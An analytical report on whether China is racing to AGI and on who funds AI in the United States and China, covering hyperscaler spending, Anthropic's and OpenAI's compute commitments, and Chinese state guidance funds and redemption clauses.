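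Commentators have offered cultural explanations, though these are hard to test. Graham Webster of Stanford sees in America a heroic story in which one laboratory reaches the frontier and opens a new era, and he sees little of that in China. In what he calls a "hot take", ChinaTalk founder Jordan Schneider attributes the American vision to science fiction that its builders read when young.

### Is China racing to AGI?

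Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted in 2025 that AGI was imminent. They also argued that China's leaders had not made AGI a national priority and that there was no sign of a crash programme like the Manhattan Project. Sheehan, who works at the Carnegie Endowment, largely agrees about the leaders. He told Thompson that Xi Jinping sees AI as enabling a huge number of industries, whereas Americans fit every new development into a story about whether AGI is close.

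In the same collection of interviews, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute calls himself an outlier for thinking that Chinese firms take AGI and recursive self-improvement more seriously than most people believe. He points out that DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, both name AGI as their goal and that other labs have talked to investors about unleashing self-improvement. DeepSeek's founder made the same commitment at a closed investor meeting in May 2026.

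*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, goes furthest, saying that DeepSeek's success confirmed a race to AGI and that AGI is also a goal of China's national government. Its main evidence is a state-backed programme in Wuhan. In 2021 a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute, Huawei and a local development zone announced a "general artificial intelligence platform" for the city's industries. A second institute, led by Peking University, followed in 2022 and built a "large-scale social simulator", which models the behaviour of a city's population to help officials govern it. The simulator's developers hope that AI will become more general by learning from this activity.

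Ó hÉigeartaigh, Loke and Sheehan write mostly about national leaders, Chorzempa about companies, and Hannas and colleagues about state institutes, so they could all be right about their own subjects. But they do disagree about what the central government wants.

Chinese policy texts support those who doubt that China is racing to AGI, though not decisively. The AI Plus opinions don't mention AGI, and in the new Five-Year Plan the government promises only to explore it. Lu (2026), a specialist at a leading Shanghai institute, wrote in June in *A Comparative Study of the Divergent Paths to Artificial General Intelligence* that China's strategic documents don't explicitly use the concept, although the Five-Year Plan had apparently done so three months earlier. Since Lu and American analysts disagree about whether Beijing has mentioned AGI, and 通用人工智能 can also mean general-purpose AI, a 2021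 platform with that phrase in its name is weak evidence of a national race. But scientists who want AGI have learned to present their work as a contribution to AI Plus, so official language may hide some of it. One of these scientists, Zheng Nanning, briefed the Politburo in April 2025.

Statements from the laboratories support Chorzempa's view, though they should be discounted somewhat because companies have reason to promote themselves. Zhang Peng described his loop shortly before Z.ai sold shares to the public. But Z.ai says AGI has been its goal since its founding, and a company that only wanted customers could promise something easier.

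Spending suggests the opposite. Z.ai had raised about $2 billion in total, according to Transformer, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. The Wuhan programme is also small. In September 2024 its main AI computing centre had a capacity of 400 petaflops, roughly that of 400 Nvidia H100 chips, if both figures refer to the same kind of arithmetic. At about that time, Elon Musk's company xAI opened a data centre in Memphis with around 100,000 H100s. Wuhan projected 30 exaflops for all its computing centres in 2025, which would equal about 30,000 H100s by the same rough conversion.

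Low spending could reflect the chip shortage, so Beijing's use of the chips it can get is better evidence of whether it is racing to AGI. A government in that race would presumably concentrate its chips in one or two projects, but Transformer reports no concerted move to do so. Beijing has also limited imports of Nvidia chips, which a government in a hurry to build AGI would hardly do.

Some Chinese work resembles recursive self-improvement without using the name. In September 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute described a "self-evolving closed loop", in which a system records how AI agents use tools and feeds the records back into training. The institute said the system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. MiniMax's claim that AI writes most of its code is similar. Qian thinks both are attempting what Americans would call recursive self-improvement,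 but she doesn't think they are hiding anything. Automated coding saves money whatever a company believes about AGI, so this work is poor evidence of intent to build it. The work could still bring a Chinese laboratory close to AGI without anyone in Beijing having decided to race.

The evidence fits a country where several companies are trying to build AGI and the state pays for some of the research, but where the leadership hasn't put AGI ahead of its other aims. That could change. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) found that Chinese policy has swung between growth and control since 2017, depending on how strong officials thought the country's technology and economy were. In November 2026 the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. Party theorists have evidently encountered the American idea, but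 so far they have treated it as a danger rather than a goal.

### What odds do Chinese researchers give themselves?

On 10 January 2026, Tsinghua University and Z.ai held the AGI-Next conference in Beijing. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* translates a panel in which the moderator asked how likely a Chinese team was to be the world's leading AI company in three to five years.

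Lin Junyang, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, called this a dangerous question. When the moderator pressed him for a number, he said 20% and called that already very optimistic. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher now at Tencent, thought the probability "quite high" but gave no figure. Tang Jie and Yang Qiang, a Hong Kong professor, gave no figure either. Yang was hopeful, above all about consumer products. Tang had warned earlier in the day that the gap with America might be widening, because American companies keep their best models closed and Chinese successes with open models make the contest look closer than it is.

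Their reasons include both limited hardware and a preference for safe work. Lin estimated that America has ten to a hundred times as much compute as China. He said that American laboratories put a huge amount of it into research on the next generation, while serving existing customers uses up most of Alibaba's. Yao named the machines that print advanced chips as a main bottleneck, but he put more weight on attitudes, saying that Chinese researchers prefer safe problems. He said they can usually reproduce a method within months once someone has shown that it works, but few will spend years on a question that may have no answer. Lin thought that rich Chinese investors were similarly cautious, and recalled wealthy Americans who backed early electric cars despite leaking roofs and fatal accidents.

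This is first-hand testimony that Chinese AI developers are less willing to take research risks, but the speakers didn't treat the difference as fixed. Yao suggested that much of it was a matter of time, since OpenAI had started earlier. Lin and Tang both said younger Chinese researchers were bolder. A laboratory with little spare compute also has good reason to avoid experiments that will probably fail, even if its staff are willing to take risks.

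The panellists also expected more gradual progress than their American counterparts. Yao noted that Anthropic's AI model, Claude, was already writing nearly all of the code for one of the company's own products, and suggested that this was a form of self-learning. He saw the change as gradual. Lin called technical progress linear, even though people experience it as explosive.

Low odds of reaching AGI first don't have to discourage a company. A 20% chance of winning cuts the expected value of the prize to a fifth if only the winner gains anything, but if a company that arrives a year later gains nearly as much, coming second is a good plan and a cheaper one. Chorzempa says that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers of this kind and hope to benefit from American work on the hardest safety and security problems.

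### Who gains from the race story?

Critics say American companies talk about a race with China because it serves their commercial interests. Transformer has collected examples going back almost a decade. In 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a Californian safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's 2025 submission on the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in requests about data centres and copyright.

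The charge is well documented, but it doesn't prove that the companies are insincere. Companies that cite China often want opposite policies. Anthropic asks for tighter controls on chip exports, arguing that China might otherwise pull ahead, while Nvidia asks for looser ones, arguing that America wins by selling its technology everywhere. At least one of them must be wrong about policy, but both could sincerely believe that there is a race. Transformer accepts that some advocates are true believers with legitimate concerns. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a widely read essay in 2024 predicting a contest for AGI, then started a fund that invests in chips and data centres. That looks like self-interest, but someone who honestly believed the forecast would also invest this way.

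The critics also have connections. Transformer based much of its article on a forthcoming paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so the article doesn't independently confirm his account in The Wire China. Transformer also discloses that its main funder, then called Open Philanthropy, supported two of the research groups that the article credits with shaping Biden's export controls.

The story of a race can be true even if people have a motive for telling it. The American half clearly is true, since American companies are racing one another whatever China does. The case for the Chinese half was weaker in 2025 than lobbyists implied, but Chinese laboratories' growing interest in self-improvement has since made it somewhat stronger. Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors fear that repeating the story could make it come true. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai when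 Washington published its 2025 action plan. The plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance, and a Chinese participant told the meeting that this line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

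## Who pays for AI in the United States, and how long will they wait?

American companies are spending far more on AI than they have earned from it so far, so how long they can continue depends partly on the people who supply the money. The largest sums come from the hyperscalers, companies that run cloud data centres on the largest scale. In January 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a total of at least $640 billion that year, close to Brookings's figure of $650 billion. By October they expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly count of their capital spending. They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

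The four companies have not yet given spending figures for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects its spending to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks a combined total of a trillion dollars is likely.

This spending has cut the four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, to about $62 billion in the year to September, from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that spreading the cost over 25 years might be more convenient, but that the opportunity didn't allow it.

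Chips also limit how long a company can wait. About 65% of Alphabet's technical investment in the quarter went to servers and networking equipment, which it generally depreciates over six years. To earn 8% a year on $100 of servers, a company needs about $22 a year from them if they last six years, or about $39 if they become obsolete after three. The buildings can last for decades, which leaves much more time for demand to catch up.

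### Where the rest of the money comes from

| Source of money | Who loses first if AI revenue disappoints | How soon they can pull out |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler profits | The hyperscalers' shareholders | Managers can cut new orders within months, but must honour signed purchases and leases |
| Venture capital | Pension funds, endowments and others that back the venture funds | Rarely before the company lists or finds a buyer, though they can refuse to join the next funding round |
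| Corporate bonds | The borrower's shareholders, then its bondholders | Any day, by selling the bond to someone else |
| Private credit | The lenders, often insurers and private funds, after any guarantor | Usually only when the loan falls due |
| Deals with suppliers | The suppliers' shareholders | Before the next instalment, if the deal sets milestones |
| Stock-market listing | Whoever holds the shares, including small investors | Any trading day, by selling to someone else |

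When an investor sells a share or bond, the company keeps the cash it raised, permanently for a share and until maturity for a bond. A company that has already raised what it needs can therefore survive impatient investors for some time, unlike one that needs another funding round next year.

Borrowing has grown especially fast. Cloud giants and data-centre developers sold nearly $368 billion of bonds between January and late October 2026, more than six times as much as a year earlier, according to *AI融资热潮席卷全球债市* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. Wider definitions give larger totals. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) cites a Federal Reserve measure above $680 billion. It also cites a Bank of England estimate that the hyperscalers' potential exposure, including off-balance-sheet commitments, is just over $4 trillion. Matt Brill,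 head of North American investment-grade credit at the fund manager Invesco, argues that credit may now determine the pace of AI (Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*).

Some of this debt is hard to see. In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging about $36 billion for a company that would buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. If Anthropic stopped paying and the chips had lost their value, the holders of a $4.5 billion junior layer would take the first losses. The chip designer Broadcom would reportedly support the chips' resale value for the more senior lenders. The arrangers meant to keep the debt off Anthropic's balance sheet, so Anthropic's own borrowing would understate what it had to pay.

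Suppliers also invest in their customers. In April 2026 Amazon promised to invest up to $25 billion in new Anthropic equity, $5 billion immediately and the rest subject to milestones. Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to the investment site InterCapital. Part of Amazon's investment therefore returns to it as sales. The sales are real, but if Anthropic failed, Amazon would lose both a customer and its investment.

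These suppliers can reduce their commitments before they have paid. Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, but by early 2026 this had become a $30 billion stake (Tech Times, *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B*, 2026). In August Nvidia also cut a proposed guarantee for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio from as much as $250 billion to less than $120 billion (Patrizio, *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*, 2026).

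The public joined in funding AI on a large scale in 2026. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, raised a record $75 billion when it listed in June, and Anthropic exceeded that in November with $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares for small investors (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026).

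### Can Anthropic afford $895 billion?

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before listing its shares. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. It had also committed to about $895.4 billion of future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace of $68 billion a year.

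The ratio is less alarming given the payment dates. About $69.8 billion, roughly one year's sales, falls due in the twelve months after September. Before the listing, Anthropic already had about $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit. Under its largest cloud contracts, it must pay Google at least $121.3 billion by July 2033, Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036 and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion by June 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

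By a rough calculation, these promises would be prudent if Anthropic's sales grew by a little under 15% a year for ten years. Compute and infrastructure cost about 58% of its revenue in the third quarter. If that share stays the same and the $895 billion falls due over ten years, Anthropic would need about $1.54 trillion in revenue over the decade, which that growth rate would produce. Sales grew by 47% in the third quarter alone. The real requirement is somewhat higher, because the stated total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026)).

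If revenue stayed at $68 billion a year, Anthropic would fall short by about $47 billion a year after the first year. Its commitments would average about $92 billion a year, and salaries and other costs would add about $23 billion, assuming they stayed near their third-quarter level and excluding a charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Its cash, its credit and the money from its listing would last about five years, or less if revenue fell, perhaps because competitors forced prices down. Price cuts and discounts already cost Anthropic about $600 million in the third quarter.

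Anthropic has committed to spend much more than its customers have committed to pay it. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. In June its customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future services. Anthropic told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly", but it expects its growth rate to decline.

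But Anthropic says its third-quarter loss came mainly from having too little long-term compute, which forced it to buy more at significantly higher short-term prices. Short contracts can also end at a bad time. Anthropic rents computing from SpaceX, whose AI division competes directly with it, and either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice. PitchBook (2026) estimates that an emergency move would cost $3 billion to $5 billion. A cautious manager in Anthropic's position might therefore sign long contracts too, so the $895 billion is not in itself a sign of recklessness.

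According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and the company says it will lose to its rivals without this. If the plan works, 15% annual growth will probably be easy.

### OpenAI's changing plans

OpenAI has changed its spending plans several times and publishes less about them. In November 2025 Altman spoke of about $1.4 trillion in commitments over eight years. In February 2026 the company told investors it planned to spend around $600 billion on compute by 2030. A July presentation put computing and infrastructure at about $856 billion (Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Stan warns that the two 2026 figures may cover different things, so the plan may have grown less than it seems.

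OpenAI's signed contracts total $730.4 billion, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). AIStockWire marks $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable, but most of OpenAI's have no disclosed cancellation terms, so outsiders can't tell how much of OpenAI's total is a firm obligation.

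In the July presentation, OpenAI forecast that its revenue would grow 77% a year, from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. Even so, it expected to spend $278 billion more than it took in over the period. That was less than the $305 billion it had forecast in May, partly because partners finance much of the construction. Those partners will also bear some of the losses if the forecast is wrong.

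OpenAI is more exposed than Anthropic to a change in investor sentiment because it needs new money sooner. When AI shares fell in October, OpenAI cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to about $20 billion, and its proposed valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). A week later it had obtained $11 billion, according to a source quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). Dina expected investors from the United Arab Emirates to be the largest backers, so some of the capital behind American AI is foreign.

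If OpenAI ran short of money, some of its suppliers would suffer more than others. EconoTimes' *Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers* (2026) reports that Bernstein analyst Mark Moerdler sees limited near-term risk for the large cloud providers but worries more about specialised firms that borrow at high rates to rent out computing power.

### Is American capital short-termist?

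There is good evidence that American financial markets encourage impatience. Listed companies report their results every quarter. *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) reports a survey of about 400 financial executives. A majority said they would avoid starting a worthwhile project if it meant missing the current quarter's earnings forecast. Venture funds also have to repay their investors, usually after about ten years.

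Neither pressure has stopped the AI boom. Alphabet reported in October that its cloud revenue had doubled to $31 billion but that its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion (Gerut 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Its shares fell 12% the next day, although slower growth in advertising clicks may also have worried investors (Rijo 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). With its October results, Alphabet also announced that spending would rise again in 2027, which suggests that its managers were not mainly concerned with the immediate share price.

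Founder control is one reason they can do this. Alphabet's founders and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg hold shares with extra votes, which let them outvote everyone else. This has let Zuckerberg keep funding virtual reality and related products, on which Meta has lost more than $70 billion since 2020. Anthropic's founders hold a special class of shares, and Mowshowitz expects them to run the company indefinitely.

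American investors have also tolerated long waits in companies they believed in. Amazon listed in 1997 and made its first annual profit in 2003. SpaceX stayed private for 24 years, but early backers who needed cash could sell their shares to later ones. Such sales make a venture fund's ten-year life less of a constraint.

Share prices suggest that investors are willing to wait for AI profits too. Anthropic began trading at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion (Combs, 2026, *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*). A buyer who wants a return of 10% a year, without dividends, needs the company to be worth about $3.9 trillion in ten years. If investors then pay 25 times yearly profits, Anthropic will have to earn about $156 billion a year, more than Alphabet earned in 2025. But a high price is only partial evidence of patience, since some buyers plan to sell soon to someone more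 optimistic.

American investors are better described as conditionally patient than as short-termist. They will wait years for profits while revenue is growing quickly, but they reconsider often. Some OpenAI investors reduced their commitments within weeks of the October sell-off. The compute contracts last much longer than the time between these reassessments.

### Is it a bubble?

People who call the boom a bubble start with the gap between spending and sales. The four hyperscalers will spend more than $700 billion in 2026. OpenAI expects about $36 billion in revenue for the year, and Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months (Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026)). These two companies account for 89% of the $1.57 trillion in signed compute contracts that AIStockWire counts. If either misses its forecasts,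 a large part of the expected demand for data centres will disappear. Some of that demand also depends on money from the suppliers.

In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry, known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, argued that hyperscalers overstate their profits by assuming that their chips will stay useful for longer than they will. The AI boom is usually compared to the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, when companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable well ahead of demand. Many of them went bankrupt, but later internet companies made good use of the cable. Chips age much faster than cable, so an AI crash would leave less useful equipment behind.

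Defenders of the spending reply that telecoms companies were building for customers who hadn't arrived, whereas AI companies can't get enough compute. Anthropic was paying extra for it in the third quarter. Microsoft lowered its forecast for capital spending by $5 billion because some capacity was late, not because demand was weak. The hyperscalers also have large profits from older businesses, so disappointing returns from AI would hurt their shareholders long before bankrupting the companies.

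This reply is convincing about today's data centres, but less so about those that will open in 2028. Every company that faces the shortage is ordering more capacity at the same time. If it all arrives as growth slows, the price of compute will fall, and companies with large minimum payments will be worse off than competitors who waited. Short-term compute prices could reveal a glut before the labs' revenue does. Investors could also lose heavily even if the technology succeeds, as many British railway shareholders did in the 1840s.

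### Would Washington bear any of the losses?

The federal government has invested little directly, and mostly in chips and energy. It exchanged about $8.9 billion in grants for its Intel stake, or $20.47 a share. If the shares became worthless, taxpayers would be in roughly the same position as if Intel had received the grants without giving up any shares. But the government also gave up its right to reclaim earlier grants if Intel failed to meet their terms. It has no deadline to sell, so it could hold the shares for a very long time if future presidents wanted to.

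Federal loans have mainly funded the power supply. In November 2025 the Department of Energy lent the electricity company Constellation $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, and Microsoft has agreed to buy the power for 20 years. Taxpayers would lose money only if Constellation defaulted. Federal procurement is also small next to private spending. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The combined maximum of $800 million is less than the four hyperscalers now spend in half a day.

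The tax system exposes the government to much larger losses. Under a July 2025 law, a company can deduct the full cost of new servers from its taxable profits in the year it starts using them. The federal rate is 21%, so a profitable company that buys $100 of servers pays $21 less tax that year. The government recovers the $21 through later taxes if the servers make money, and loses it if they earn nothing.

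A federal rescue of AI companies would cost far more. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal guarantee could make it cheaper to finance chips, then said that the company was not seeking one. David Sacks, the White House adviser, replied that there would be "no federal bailout for AI", because other companies would replace any that failed. That reasoning works for a single laboratory, but it would be harder to apply if several failed together and their debts threatened insurers and pension funds, particularly for an administration that says it must not lose to China.

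## Who pays for AI in China, and how long will they wait?

Chinese AI companies raise far less money than American ones, and a much larger share of it comes from the state. Some state funds can wait twenty years for a return, but the start-ups that end up with their money often have only three to five years to show results. Companies that can pay for AI out of other profits escape much of this pressure. One of them, DeepSeek, took no outside money until 2026.

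### How the state became the main venture investor

Foreign venture capital helped build China's internet industry. Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* lists Goldman Sachs and IDG among the early backers of companies like Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. Deals that included a foreign investor made up 54.8% of Chinese venture capital by value in 2018, but only about 20% in 2023. Dollar funds received nearly 14% of the money going into Chinese venture capital in 2021 and barely 1% by early 2025. Relations with Washington had worsened, and in August 2023 President Biden ordered restrictions on American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. Many foreign firms shrank their Chinese business or left before the order took effect in January 2025.

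Private Chinese investors couldn't fill the gap. Financial rules introduced in 2018 had restricted the savings products that supplied much of their money. Venture investors also need a way to sell their shares, usually a stock market listing. Beijing's crackdown on technology companies in 2021 and an American law on auditing made a New York listing unrealistic for most start-ups. By 2024 venture fundraising had fallen to its lowest level in almost a decade, and state-owned investors supplied 82% of the new money going into funds.

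Other estimates of the state's share are lower. Caixin's *Impatient State Investors Hamstring Drive for ‘Patient Capital’ to Lead Growth* (2024) puts it at 77.8%. In KrASIA's *Beneath the bureaucracy*, a partner at the investment bank Lighthouse Capital says that state-backed investors supplied 41% of the money in yuan funds in 2023, up from 20% in 2014. The share is unlikely to have nearly doubled in a single year, so the estimates probably define state investors differently. A high share also partly reflects the withdrawal of other investors, because the state's share can rise as the market shrinks even if the state spends no more.

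### Guidance funds

The main channel for this money is the government guidance fund. A central or local government puts in the first money and chooses the sector, such as chips. A professional manager then raises more from companies and private investors, and buys shares in start-ups or in smaller funds that invest in them. If a start-up goes public or is acquired, the fund sells its shares and divides the proceeds among its backers.

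Officials are supposed to let fund managers choose the companies. But they often intervene, according to *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China* by Wei, Ang and Jia. The paper cites a survey in which government departments had the final say over investments in 29% of funds and sat on the investment committee in 25%.

Totals for these funds often include money they have not yet raised. In 2021 China had 1,849 guidance funds with a combined target of 10.18 trillion yuan, or about $1.5 trillion. Wei and colleagues found that only 26% had reached their target and only about a third had made any investments. Wang gives a total of 7.7 trillion yuan for the end of 2024, but this also counts commitments, including some to infrastructure, rather than money paid in. Nearly a quarter of guidance fund capital between 2000 and 2023 went to companies with some connection to AI.

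The central government runs the largest funds that matter for AI.

| Fund | Began | Size in yuan | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Big Fund", first phase | 2014 | 138.7 billion | Chip factories and their suppliers |
| "Big Fund", second phase | 2019 | 204 billion | The same |
| "Big Fund", third phase | 2024 | 344 billion | The same, with more for AI chips and chipmaking equipment |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | January 2025 | 60 billion | Young companies throughout the AI supply chain |
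| National venture capital guidance fund | December 2025 | 100 billion from the government, with a target of 1 trillion | Young companies in chips, quantum technology, biomedicine and other sciences |

The Big Fund, officially the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, has bought shares in China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, the memory maker YMTC and several equipment suppliers. Its third phase, at about $47.5 billion, is nearly as large as the CHIPS Act's funding for semiconductors. The American money went mostly into grants, whereas the Big Fund owns shares it can sell. The first phase had earned a 125% return by 2019, according to Wei and colleagues. The government took part of the 60 billion yuan AI fund from the Big Fund's third phase, so not all of it is new money.

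The newest fund has the longest horizon. *China Launches CNY1 Trillion Venture Capital Guidance Fund to Back Hard Technology* (Zhu, 2025) reports that the fund has ten years to invest and another ten to sell its holdings. A finance ministry official said the ministry would judge it on policy results and compliance rather than on the profit or loss of a single project or year.

The government has put in only 100 billion of the trillion yuan in that headline, and hopes that regional funds, smaller funds and private investors will add the other 900 billion. Wang reports that the three regional funds registered between 30 billion and 47 billion yuan each, so together they hold at most 141 billion. The smaller funds beneath them can raise more, but earlier guidance funds attracted little private money. In 2016 the national auditor looked at 235 of those earlier funds and found that private capital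 made up only 15% of what they had raised.

### How twenty years becomes three to five

Beijing's money passes through several sets of hands, and most of them face a deadline shorter than its own.

The Party moves local officials to new posts every three to five years and promotes them partly on what they achieved in the last one. A new factory helps a mayor whose review is in 2028, but a laboratory that might produce something in 2040 is of little use. Many local governments therefore require the companies and funds they back to bring a certain amount of business to the district, a reinvestment condition known as *fantou* (返投). As a result, a robotics start-up may build an assembly plant before it has a robot good enough to manufacture. One adviser told KrASIA that state investors calculate what a deal will add to jobs, taxes, GDP and fixed assets, and that local Party secretaries often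 have to approve it.

A fund can also lose its sponsor when the leadership changes. Wei and colleagues interviewed a private equity executive who said that new leaders neglect their predecessors' funds and set up their own, because they don't want responsibility for the old ones. This is a serious weakness in a twenty-year plan, because the district will probably change leaders at least four times.

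Officials also have little to gain from financial risk, since they don't share in the profit if an investment succeeds. If it fails, investigators may accuse them of losing state assets, a particular worry since Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign. The same executive said that local governments like to boast about the target size of a fund but hold back from investing the money. According to Caixin, many state investors also face annual performance reviews, and they often resist fund managers who are willing to wait.

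Private funds also have deadlines. Chinese venture funds often run for five to seven years, compared with about ten in America. A seven-year fund that buys shares in its third year has four years left to sell them. That is a short time to develop a chip, and Chinese stock exchanges have made listing harder.

Investors have responded by asking for redemption clauses, which make a company buy back an investor's stake, with interest, if it misses a target such as a listing date or a level of revenue. Wang reports that more than 80% of Chinese venture and private equity deals contain one. In about two-thirds of those deals, the founder is also personally liable.

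Suppose an investor puts 100 million yuan into a company under a contract that sets simple interest of 8% a year and a five-year deadline for listing. If the company misses the deadline, it owes the investor 140 million yuan, the original 100 million plus 40 million in interest. A company that couldn't list probably doesn't have that much to spare, so a founder who guaranteed the payment owes whatever the company can't pay. Investors have begun to pursue founders' personal assets and to have founders who can't pay put on a national blacklist of debtors.

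The clause can change which projects a founder chooses. Imagine one with two options:

- An ambitious project has a 20% chance of making the founder's shares worth 1 billion yuan and an 80% chance of leaving them worthless. On average it is worth 200 million.
- A modest project has a 90% chance of making the shares worth 150 million and a 10% chance of leaving them worthless. On average it is worth 135 million.

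A risk-neutral founder would choose the ambitious project if failure carried no personal debt. If failure leaves the founder owing 140 million, the ambitious project's average value falls by 112 million, to 88 million, while the modest project's falls by only 14 million, to 121 million. The founder then chooses the modest project, despite being no more cautious than before. Few founders could pay 140 million, which limits their financial loss, but those who can't pay still face bankruptcy and the blacklist.

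Even a patient investor may have to enforce the buyback clause. Under guidance from China's Supreme People's Court, investors must use a buyback right within six months of the missed target. An investor who waits another year risks losing the right, and one who acts later than others may find that they have already taken the available cash. These pressures may help explain why the companies in Xi Chunying's essay want AI products to cover their costs within six months or a year.

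Even a patient Chinese fund manager has good reason to hurry if he or she has no easy way to sell shares and state backers are asking for their money back. American venture contracts sometimes include redemption rights too, but founders in the United States are rarely personally liable, so a founder whose company fails can usually start again.

### Has Beijing made it safer to fail?

The central government knows about the problem. In April 2024 the Politburo called for more "patient capital", and in January 2025 the State Council issued guidelines for government investment funds. According to KrASIA, the main changes are longer periods between performance reviews, more tolerance of failed investments, more ways for funds to sell their holdings, and an end to funds whose only purpose is to lure companies to a district. The guidelines also encourage local governments to lower or drop their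 reinvestment requirements. The twenty-year national fund follows the same approach, at least in how the finance ministry says it will judge its results.

Evidence that the 2025 guidelines have had any effect is thin and mostly indirect. Some local governments had already relaxed their rules on who takes the blame for losses, and Caixin found in October 2024 that this had made little difference in practice. In 2026, Wang still described reinvestment requirements as popular with officials and said that founders faced demands for a return within three to five years. That suggests the guidelines hadn't changed much after a year or so, although she relied on interviews and didn't compare contracts from before and after. However, an adviser told KrASIA that investment officers who once cared only about land-use targets had started asking whether anyone wanted the product.

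A year is also a short time for such a test. The rules on tolerating failure matter most when an investment fails, and officials who backed a start-up in 2025 may not find out for several years whether the rules will protect them. By then, the auditors who decide may work for a different mayor.

### What the waste has bought

The state has wasted a great deal of money on AI. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so many Chinese companies built language models that people called the contest the Hundred Model War. By mid-2023 China had at least 130 models, many of them nearly identical. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, called the contest a significant waste of resources, particularly computing power. Companies and local governments proposed more than 500 data centres in 2023 and 2024. Many of those built have stood idle or run at 20% to 30% of capacity, and developers have scrapped more than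 100 projects.

Officials' incentives explain much of this. An official who puts public money into a sector that Beijing has just named is hard to blame if the investment fails, because other officials did the same. In November 2023 the industry ministry published guidelines that singled out humanoid robots. Provinces wrote their own plans and set up funds, and within two years China had more than 150 manufacturers. Investing in the same sector protects each official's career but makes it more likely that many funds will lose money at once.

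Yet the same kind of funding helped build some very successful industries. Wei and colleagues name two private companies that received money from guidance funds: BOE, now the world's largest maker of displays, and CATL, now the largest maker of lithium-ion batteries. In 2009 E-Town Capital, the investment arm of a Beijing development zone, contributed land to help finance a BOE factory. By 2015 it had sold its stake and recovered 5 billion yuan. KrASIA reports that the industrial park around the factory now generates more than 100 billion yuan a year and employs around 20,000 people. E-Town waited about six years, longer than most officials stay in a post but far less than twenty.

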